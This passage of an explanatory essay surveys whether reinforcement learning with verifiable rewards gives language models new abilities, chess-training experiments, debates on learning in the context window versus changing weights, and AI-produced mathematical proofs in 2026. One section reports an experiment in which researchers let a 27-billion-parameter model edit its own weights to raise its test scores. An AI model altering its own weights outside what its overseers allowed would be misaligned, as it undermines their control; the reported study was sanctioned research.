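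The cost of running models also falls quickly. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, so the cost fell by less, about two thirds in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It warns that this may slow down, since very small models may be unable to do some tasks however well developers train them.

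Another weakness of Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking time is that it only makes sense for tasks where either one would work. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier versions could not do with any amount of thinking time.

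## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model more reliable at tasks the base model could already do occasionally. If so, pretraining sets the limit on what the model can do, and longer RLVR on the same base model would not raise that limit. Cheaper reinforcement learning would not help much either.

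### Problems that give no signal

The suspicion starts from the fact, mentioned earlier, that RLVR learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write out the calculation for the widely used GRPO method. Attempt i in a group gets a reward r_i of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and its advantage is

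A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + ε)

Here m is the average reward in the group, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it has an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures has about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero.

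A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will have at least one success in about 15% of its groups of 16 attempts, so it gets a training signal roughly every seventh time the problem comes up. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about 0.16% of groups contain a success, and training would have to return to the problem about 625 times, on average, before a group contained one. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play without this difficulty because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both play.

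The argument is incomplete, because a model uses the same weights for every problem, and practice on problems it sometimes solves may improve its chances on one it has never solved. Theory alone doesn't settle how often this happens. Researchers have mostly studied the question by giving base models a very large number of attempts.

### Base models with many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after RLVR. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems.

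The comparison can reverse as k grows. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 128 | 86% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is about eight times better with a single attempt, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

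Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, mostly with 7 to 72 billion parameters, across several training algorithms and tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or beat them at large k. The trained models solved very few problems that the base models could not, and failed on many that the base models could solve. As training went on, pass@1 rose but pass@256 did not. Yue and colleagues also compared six popular RLVR algorithms, which performed similarly.

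The trained models' answers did not look new either, because the base model assigned them quite high probabilities. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model that was close to the frontier in mid-2025, gave similar results to the smaller models.

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions. Unlike models trained with RLVR, distilled models stayed ahead of their base models at large k. The networks could therefore learn more than RLVR had taught them, which suggests that RLVR's results were limited by the training method rather than by what the networks can represent.

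Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why reinforcement learning discovered new strategies in Go but apparently not in language models. The first is that a language model has far more possibilities to search. They estimate about 10^10,000 possible responses, compared with about 10^768 possible sequences in Go. The second is that a language model explores by sampling one token after another, and pretraining keeps those samples close to familiar solutions, though without pretraining the model would almost never earn a reward. They restrict their conclusion to the RLVR methods then current in the open-source community and propose several ways to overcome the limit, including better exploration, feedback on intermediate steps, and tools that bring in outside information.

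Lucky guesses complicate the measurement. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by requiring programs to pass every test, using some mathematics problems with answers too complicated to guess, and reading a sample of the AIME solutions. According to Cai and colleagues, other studies that consider the reasoning as well as the answer reach conclusions more favourable to RLVR.

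A base model's limit is also hard to define. A model that gives every token at least a small probability would eventually produce every correct answer, much as exhaustive search would eventually play perfect chess. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a given number of attempts. A thousand attempts may be practical when a computer can check the answers. When answers are hard to check, a correct one among a thousand wrong ones is of little use, and pass@1 is the better measure of what the model can do.

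### Sharper steps

Improving each step of a task can raise the success rate on the whole task by a much larger factor. Suppose a task has five independent steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 20% of the time completes the task with probability 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. At 90% per step, the probability is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The weaker model would have about a 96% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, even though it can do each step some of the time.

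Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether RLVR can produce this effect. They invented four systems of symbols with their own rules, so that the models could not have memorized the answers. In one, the models combine two three-letter sequences by adding the alphabet positions of their matching letters, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems involved coded numbers, knitting instructions and the moves of a Rubik's cube.

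The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, with 3,200 examples from each system. They then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable after training, meaning that the trained model succeeded at least 12.5% of the time. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%. The correlation between the success rate on whole problems and the product of the success rates on their steps was between 0.69 and 0.96.

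A model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%, so the base model may have been able to solve some of these problems with more attempts. Even so, the increase to 60% is large. The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, because it maximizes the average reward and can weaken one skill while improving others. Qwen models declined much less.

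Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which also argues that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Whether to call the result a new ability depends on the standard. If "new" means achievable with feasible resources when it was not before, a rise from 0.03% to 59% can easily qualify. Someone who allows the base model 10,000 attempts would disagree, since it would probably succeed about three times. Much of the apparent conflict with Yue and colleagues comes from this difference in standards, and both sides can accept the same numbers.

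### When only the final answer counts

Each training problem in that experiment had one step, so every correct step earned a reward. In ordinary RLVR, the model usually writes a long solution and gets a reward only if the final answer is right. That reward is only indirect evidence of which steps were useful.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyze this case mathematically. In their simplified model, a system already has a set of basic operations and has to learn which one to use at each point. Whether training favours an operation depends on the ratio

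ρ = P(success if the operation is chosen) / P(success if it is not chosen)

If ρ is above 1, the operation becomes more likely, and if ρ is below 1, it becomes less likely.

This can push a weak model away from the right method. Suppose the model completes the correct method for a problem only 2% of the time, because it makes mistakes in the later steps. All its other approaches amount to guessing and give the right answer 5% of the time. Then ρ is 0.4 for the correct method, and training makes the model guess more. If better pretraining had raised the method's success rate to 20%, ρ would be 4 and the same training rule would favour the correct method.

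Barzilai and colleagues prove that when the correct operations always have a large enough advantage of this kind, training finds the right sequence after a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. Without that advantage, training can settle on a worse sequence or take exponentially long. The advantage can be missing in parity, where a calculation that leaves out even one random bit is right only half the time. A partly correct solution therefore gets no more reward than a guess, so the model can't learn to count the bits one at a time.

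The proofs assume a model that starts with all the basic operations, so they don't show whether RLVR can create a missing one. They do explain how the same training could succeed with a strong base model and fail with a weak one.

### Teaching problems just out of reach

If the obstacle is that hard problems give no signal, developers could try making them slightly easier. Cai and colleagues do this with a curriculum that adapts to each model. They first give the model 256 attempts at every training problem, repeat this three times, and sort the problems by how soon the first correct answer appears. Problems in the "frontier" group take between 33 and 256 attempts on average, and those in the "beyond" group take more.

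Next, the researchers choose ten problems from each of these two groups, all near the limit of what the model can solve, and train it on a teacher's detailed solutions to them. They then train the model with ordinary GRPO on a mix of problems that gives it enough successes to learn from. Finally, they measure the updated model again and repeat the procedure, for three rounds in total.

They tested the method on five models with seven or eight billion parameters, using two years of AIME problems and a broader set of mathematics problems. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

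This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning by itself, because the teacher supplies solutions and distillation also raises pass@k. But the teacher's solutions cover only about 60 problems, 20 in each of three rounds, far fewer than large-scale distillation typically uses. Adding a teacher changes the data, so it counts as a new learning method in the sense used here. If such a small change can raise the limit, developers may not need a major new idea to get past it.

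### Rare strategies and new ones

Longer training may help without a teacher. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged reinforcement learning increased the range of problems a model could solve. In their own experiments, published in October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both increases and decreases in that range.

The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The Gemma model had already been instruction-trained, so it was not strictly a base model. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. They also trained a version of the Qwen model with 5,000 programming problems added.

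The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. But on a task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The Gemma model's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell.

The BoxNet result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the no-signal argument. The Qwen model had failed 1,024 times on each of about two thirds of these problems, yet it could solve some of them after training on a different subject. The training data also mattered. On a set of competitive programming problems, results at large k moved in opposite directions for the version trained on mathematics alone and the version also trained on programming problems.

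Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's solutions before and after the mathematics training. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and collected 16 responses per question from each version. A language model summarized the strategy behind each response and grouped similar strategies, ignoring differences in notation or arithmetic. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

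But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses (12.7%) used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming question, the model had to find each place where one pattern occurs close to another. The original model compared the occurrences pair by pair in all 16 responses. After training, it used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to search, in 11 of 16 responses.

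Sixteen responses are too few to show that a strategy was absent. If the original model uses a strategy 5% of the time, about 44% of sixteen-response samples will not include it. For a strategy it uses 1% of the time, the figure is about 85%. The 12.7% figure therefore includes strategies that were only uncommon. The model could already use binary search before training, because it did so on another question in the same study.

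Cheng and colleagues' theory also explains their results without the model gaining any new strategies. In a simplified model, reinforcement learning eventually keeps only the strategies that worked most often on related training problems, in the same proportions as the base model used them. Suppose the base model chooses strategies A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and B and C work equally often on the training problems, and more often than A. The trained model would drop A and choose B 60% and C 40% of the time. It would then fail on any similar problem that only A can solve.

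The same process can increase pass@1024. A base model that finds the right strategy once in 4,000 attempts has only about a 23% chance of finding it in 1,024. If training on other problems raises the rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly find it. This counts as reweighting in the theory, but it lets a user with a budget of 1,024 attempts solve a problem that the base model would probably have failed.

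These experiments therefore contradict the claim that RLVR can never extend what a model solves with a given number of attempts. They don't show whether RLVR can create a strategy to which the base model gave practically no probability. Counting attempts can't settle that, because no number of failures proves that a probability is zero.

### Small language models learning chess

Chess offers a cleaner test because an engine can judge every move and researchers can control how much chess a model has seen. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three general language models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 19,000 puzzle positions. Each prompt gave the position and its legal moves, and the model had to reason in words before choosing a move.

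The researchers tried two kinds of reward. The first was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The second was a graded reward, equal to the chance of winning after the move as estimated by DeepMind's 270-million-weight chess network. Training with the first reward failed completely for two of the three models, as expected if they rarely found the best move. The graded reward usually worked better because it scores some wrong moves higher than others.

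Yet all the models levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved. Hwang and colleagues compare this with 66.5% for chess models rated 1800 and 60–80% for human experts. A lack of feedback can't fully explain this plateau, because the graded reward provided feedback on almost every move. Training the models first on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 did not raise the plateau.

Hwang and colleagues blame the models' lack of chess knowledge. The original models scored 0% when given a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position. When asked to pick the better of two moves, the best of them were right only a little over half the time, which is close to chance. A model that loses track of the pieces after a few moves can't calculate ahead, whatever reward it gets for its final choice.

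If this explanation is right, more chess training before reinforcement learning should help, and it did in *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026). The researchers started with a Qwen model of the same generation and size as one of Hwang's. Before applying reinforcement learning, they trained it on 60 million tokens of mostly single best moves and another 60 million of mostly longer sequences of good moves. After reinforcement learning, the model outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tests. Measurements made before reinforcement learning, such as how often the model made false statements about the board, helped predict how well it would play afterwards.

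Dionisopoulos and colleagues also found that better moves did not always come with better reasoning. When a model had first been trained mainly on single best moves, reinforcement learning produced strong play but explanations that did not match the chosen move. Models first trained on sequences of moves reached similar strength and gave more consistent explanations.

Shen and colleagues controlled what their models knew about chess from the start. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters only on chess, using up to 52 billion tokens of human games from Lichess. They then trained the models to write out possible continuations before moving. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

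The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the higher its puzzle score tended to be after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, and it was stronger after more reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on mathematical text followed the same pattern, so the pattern isn't limited to chess.

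Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout. Pass@16 improved sharply at first for a model with 20 million parameters, but hardly changed for the larger models and sometimes fell. More pretraining was often a better way to raise pass@16.

Because each position has a limited number of legal moves, Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of each move before and after training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it also lifted some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it reinforced wrong moves too, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat. A uniform sharpening of the move probabilities, like that from lowering the model's temperature, did not fit these changes well.

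Shen and colleagues call such moves nearly absent, but a move with a probability just under 5% would still turn up in 16 attempts more than half the time. The threshold matters more for a whole puzzle. If the solution takes three moves, each with a probability of 5%, the model would find all three about once in 8,000 attempts, so raising each probability could let it solve a puzzle it almost never solved before.

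The models' written calculations improved more in breadth than in depth. The models considered more candidate moves and better ones, and more often chose the best one they had considered. They still had trouble finding continuations longer than five moves.

### How well general language models play chess in late 2026

The strongest general models now play chess far better than the small models in these experiments. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several of the strongest models play 32 games each against eight chess programs. They converted the results to Lichess ratings, which run higher than ordinary tournament ratings. The table also includes Queen, a chess model they built.

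| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

At these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score between four and five points in 100 games against a median grandmaster. It did better on puzzles than that gap suggests, predicting a whole line of play without a serious mistake in 67% of 1,000 tactical puzzles. The 25–30% reported by Hwang and colleagues is not directly comparable, because they used different puzzles and counted only the best move.

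Newer models are stronger still, but their ratings come from games between language models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results up to November from Game Arena, a competition run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1648 points, GPT-6 Astra had 1437, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 both had 1315. The scale gives the weakest model zero points, so these scores are not equivalent to human ratings.

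Gemini 3.1 Pro appears on both lists, which allows a rough comparison between them. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 333 points above it in Game Arena. If rating differences were the same on the Lichess scale, Gemini 4 Carbon would be rated about 2530, close to the median international master, and GPT-6 Astra about 2320. These estimates could easily be off by a hundred points or more, because they depend on 32 games and on the assumption that a lead over other language models carries over to chess programs and people.

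Even the higher estimate is far below Stockfish's rating. It is also below the 2895 that DeepMind's small chess network reached against humans on Lichess, although that network has a tiny fraction of the weights of a leading language model. General models are still improving, however. *Game Arena* (2026), an earlier study, found large differences between the leading models of February, with Gemini 3 Pro 552 points ahead of Grok 4. Being near the frontier in general therefore does not guarantee a particular level of chess.

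Hwang and colleagues' plateau shows that reinforcement learning on a few thousand puzzles could not make up for missing chess knowledge in small models, and the later chess experiments support that explanation. The plateau therefore doesn't show how well language models can play. The leading models' ratings can't be used to test the explanation, because they don't show how much chess each developer included in pretraining or reinforcement learning. They also don't show how strong such a model would become if it were trained heavily on chess.

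Queen shows how much a different method can add. Bhaskar and colleagues built it by connecting a small language model to one of Leela's chess networks and training it to answer questions about the board. They then had the model explain the positions after several candidate moves, combined those explanations into a better one for the current position, and trained the model on the result. They used Stockfish to filter out explanations that recommended worse moves. Seven rounds of this training raised the model's rating from 1782 to 2697. Queen was rated almost 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it has only four billion parameters, which its developers estimate is about a thousandth as many as the leading models have.

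Most of that chess knowledge probably came from Leela and Stockfish. When the researchers removed the Leela network from an early version and described the board in words instead, the model lost every game. The method depends on an existing expert system, so it can't produce a capability that no machine has yet.

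## Learning in the context window and learning by changing weights

The training methods compared so far all improve a model by changing its weights. After release, a language model with frozen weights can learn only from its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that such a model forgets whatever you explained to it when you start a new conversation.

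Saved notes and longer context windows reduce forgetting. Byrnes thinks they don't address the larger part of the problem, which is building new knowledge. He says no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into the expert they might become after 20 years of work in a field.

### Byrnes's argument step by step

Byrnes published his argument in March 2026. He starts from systems that clearly do keep learning, such as the deep Q network that DeepMind trained to play Atari games in 2013. For each situation s and action a, this network estimates the total future reward, Q(s, a). After a move, training shifts the estimate towards

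r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

r is the reward the move earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The constant γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the highest estimate in the new situation is 5, the target is 5.5, so training raises an estimate of 4 toward it. After enough of these small corrections, the network plays well without having seen an expert play.

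The argument then runs as follows.

1. A learner like this keeps improving because every update changes its weights, and later updates build on earlier ones.
2. Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the learner's moves as it improves. They then freeze the transformer's weights.
3. To go on matching the learner, the frozen transformer would have to work out what millions of updates do to the learner's weights. It would have to do this with its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.
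4. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out.
5. A program that carries them out is running the learner's own algorithm, so the learning no longer comes from imitation.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator such as Solomonoff induction would imitate a deep Q network as it learns, because the network and its update rule together form a computable process. Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, containing only what a transformer can compute with fixed weights. It converges on the closest match to the learner in that space, and Byrnes expects that match to be poor over millions of steps.

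Byrnes also accepts that activations can reproduce a few weight updates, which von Oswald and colleagues studied in 2022. His claim is therefore about how much learning activations can reproduce. A language model may be good at imitating a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, if such people appear in its training data. Byrnes doubts that it could imitate the month of learning itself in a way that would carry over to years of work in a field nobody has written about. He imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a virtual world for 100 years and having them come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He thinks language models might match what such a group does in one minute, because people can't build many new concepts in a minute either.

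In the discussion under the post, Byrnes added that he thinks RLVR can't teach a frozen model to keep learning either, since step 4 applies however the model got its weights. This matters for step 3 of the chess argument because current AI training is not imitation alone. But he asks readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. A system might get very far on what it learned before its weights were frozen.

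### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes illustrates the claim with an imagined language model whose training data contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and nothing that depends on it. Someone then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer, and develop the subject further.

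Byrnes predicts that it could not. The concepts of linear algebra depend on each other, so a typical sentence in the textbook connects one unfamiliar idea to another. A human student would struggle too, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and the same sentence would make sense, whereas the model's weights would not change as it read.

His critics replied that a model doesn't have to understand the book in one pass, because it can write down its reasoning. A transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in sequence. But each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, it goes through a million layers in sequence, so the limit on serial steps largely disappears.

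One critic added that stored activations can serve the same purpose as updated weights. A transformer keeps the activations for every token it has read and can use them when it processes later tokens. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a good explanation, the stored activations for that explanation could hold the new concept for later use.

Byrnes answered that stored activations never pass information from later layers back to earlier ones. A result from layer 7 can't reach layer 4 at a later token unless the model puts it into words, which then become more text to interpret, like the textbooks. At every token, the model reads the textbooks and its own notes with the same weights, and it has one pass through its layers to make sense of them. Byrnes doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never encountered matrices.

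By a rough calculation, 10,000 tokens of written notes could record about 1% of the state of a small network. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most about 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry at most about 170,000 bits. A network with a million weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 million bits. This doesn't settle the matter, because most of those bits may be useless, and a good explanation can be short. But a model tracking another network's weights in writing would need very long notes.

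The critic was not convinced that a suitable text is impossible, because reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, to notice when it has not understood something, and to try another explanation. The process might be slow and messy, as the human development of linear algebra was. Byrnes grants that a model could in a trivial sense compute anything by following instructions step by step, like the person who carries out Stockfish's calculations on paper, but he doesn't count this as understanding the subject.

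Another objection was that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of an expert programmer's work, since a human would learn a good deal in those hours. Byrnes replied that a model needn't learn anything to do this, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could complete such tasks by recombining what they already knew.

That reply helps explain the success of current models, but makes his claim less important for forecasting. One of the critics argued that AI research may need little new learning of the linear algebra kind, because the basic concepts of statistics, machine learning and computer science already exist and many easy improvements remain. If so, models with frozen weights could automate much of that research, and might find a better learning method in doing so.

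Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. It would be hard to do, since removing everything that depends on linear algebra would also remove most of modern physics, statistics and machine learning. An easier version could use an invented formal system in which each layer of definitions builds on the one before. Researchers could give one copy of a model the textbook in its context window, train another copy on the same text and exercises, and see whether the gap between them widens with the number of layers. If Byrnes's argument is correct, it should.

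### Chess from the context window

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a language model can learn the rules of chess from its input but can't learn from that input to play as well as the best humans, even with as much data as they had. He doesn't expect longer contexts or scaling pretraining further to change this before useful text runs out.

The player who took longest to reach master level in the Buenos Aires study had time for about 5,900 games. At 80 moves per game, counting both sides, and three tokens per move, that is about 1.4 million tokens. A context window of a few million tokens could hold all of these games, with room for notes, so the amount of data is not the obstacle.

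Nesov relied on his impression of models such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, not on a controlled test, and newer models have since overtaken those. Learning in the context window is also hard to test with chess, because language models have seen huge numbers of chess games in training. The high rating of a model like Gemini 4 Carbon therefore doesn't show what it could learn from its context window. A fair test would need a new game of similar depth.

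Nesov doesn't think the limit is fundamental. A model could carry a large internal state forward as it reads, and feed it back into its early layers without turning it into words. He estimates that current hardware could give each user a private 85-gigabyte state, large enough to hold real skills, for about $10 per million tokens. He argues that researchers still lack a way to train the model to update that state well. Pretraining produces only weak learning of this kind.

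Nesov thinks that language models acquire deep skills only through RLVR, and that developers have to prepare the tasks for each new skill. So he expects more from automating that preparation. A gigawatt of computing costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. At $10 per million tokens, that pays for 300 trillion tokens. If the model makes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each task, the budget covers almost a billion tasks. Someone replied that chess may be an expensive skill to learn by RLVR because the model has no search like AlphaZero's to learn from. In that case, Nesov's example would be evidence of a budget limit on one skill, but would provide little evidence about learning in general.

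### Tests of in-context reinforcement learning

Several research groups have tried to do what Byrnes considers impossible. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement learning programs improving at many tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the record so far. With its weights frozen, the transformer still got better at new tasks as it gained experience with them, apparently because it had learned how to learn.

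Critics objected that the tasks were simple and very similar. If every task is to find a hidden goal in the same kind of room, a model only needs to search until it finds the goal and then return there. It would show a rising learning curve without having learned a general method of improvement.

Later work used more varied tasks. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* describes a transformer trained on records of one program learning one task, with the images and actions scrambled in many different ways. The transformer could then learn some quite different control tasks. One graph in the paper seems to show it overtaking the program it had imitated. Byrnes suspected that the program had kept improving past the end of the graph, and that the transformer had trained on that later, better performance. The person who had cited the graph agreed that this was probably right.

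Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take an hour to find a monster's weak point in a video game, then beating it yourself in five minutes. You have learned where the weak point is, but not how to find one. As a test, he proposes stopping the recording while the original program is still far from its best, training a transformer on that part alone, and seeing whether it continues to improve past anything it saw. He knows of no paper that reports such a result. OmniRL, a related system trained on large numbers of randomly generated tasks, does adapt to new ones, but it doesn't outperform good programs trained directly on those tasks.

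For very small learners, imitation does seem to work. One reader trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The method always plays the machine with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays on that machine. The second term favours machines that the player has rarely tried. The network saw only sequences of 50 plays, yet it went on learning up to the 100th.

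This counts against the slogan that imitation can't teach continual learning, but it does little to weaken Byrnes's argument. With ten machines, the method has to store only 20 numbers, a count and an average for each machine, and it applies the same short formula every time. A network can easily hold 20 numbers in its activations, but a deep Q network has to store all of its weights. The results so far fit the view that frozen models can imitate learners with a small memory. No published experiment seems to show a frozen model imitating a large learner beyond what was in the model's training data.

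### Writing experience into the weights

Even if Byrnes is right, developers can still add a procedure that changes the weights after release. He leaves open in his post whether this would work, though in the discussion he doubted that language models could invent new concepts and train themselves on them. One critic thinks small additions would probably be enough, such as occasionally training a model on its own best reasoning.

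AI companies already use the simplest form of learning from experience by changing weights. They release new models every few months, and successful work by one model can become training data for the next. Each model's weights stay fixed after release, but the series of models learns, slowly and with a lot of human help.

Faster methods of changing weights are appearing, such as Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026. It trains one network to write weights for another. LoRA adjusts a model by adding a small correction to each large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction can be the product of a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 table, which together contain about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full table. Finding these numbers normally takes many steps of gradient descent. Sakana's network reads a document and produces them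 at once, by predicting roughly where the training would have led. Byrnes likes the idea but doesn't count it as continual learning in his sense, because it stores information and does not build one new concept on top of another.

One study compared current methods on standard language-model tests turned into sequences of tasks, in which new subjects arrive and old facts go out of date. Methods that only rewrite the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later stages. Training on a teacher's outputs accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Compressing the context reduced computation but didn't help the model much with new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use handled changing facts best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

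In a more unusual experiment, researchers from several American universities gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice math problems, according to *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The model could write programs that changed its weights, then compare the edited version with the original.

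The model found that most of its failures were not mistakes in reasoning. It kept going, sometimes repeating itself, until it ran out of space. In one session it identified a direction u in its internal activity that distinguished such answers from finished ones, and weakened it by changing two tables of weights W to

W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

This removes 5% of the output's component along u. It raised the model's score on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. A later, simpler edit worked better. The model added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers and then solved 63.8% of 490 new problems, about 32 more problems than before. Models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters failed at this. The two larger ones did not act on their own test results and made themselves worse.

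So a frozen model can improve its own weights without gradient descent, at least once it is large enough. But the gain came from finishing answers the model could already work out. Adding 0.5 to a setting can't store a new branch of mathematics. The experiment also doesn't show whether repeated editing would keep producing gains.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

In the spring of 2026, Byrnes cited mathematicians' opinions as evidence for his view. He wrote that language models had achieved impressive results but had not come up with useful new ways of thinking about a subject. Since then, AI systems have solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics.

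In October, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but the conjecture implies that they do so only briefly, so the average over a period of time is much milder than the worst moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model proved it in every dimension, which also settled the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. It produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on October 18, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day.

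*王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the proof introduces a new auxiliary partial differential equation, which *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) describes as the key to the proof. An auxiliary equation is one that a mathematician makes up to learn something about another equation. The technique is old, but nobody had found an equation that worked for this problem.

More is known about how Claude, Anthropic's model, solved the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, which are rules that transform the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In finite dimensions, every linear operator on a complex space of at least two dimensions has an invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space. The question was whether this holds for every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional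 Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without such a subspace in more general spaces.

Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no for Hilbert spaces too. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the sequence of events. An internal research model was already working on the problem when, on November 5, it read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. It had a proof by November 14. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the five-page presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that an independent rebuild of the Lean proof confirmed that the formal statement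 is about Hilbert spaces.

OpenAI's result was about hyperinvariant subspaces, which stay in place under every operator that commutes with the given one. Both constructions assemble an operator from finite blocks. OpenAI's model kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. That can't work for the harder problem. If a projection P commutes with an operator T, and x is a point that P leaves where it is, then

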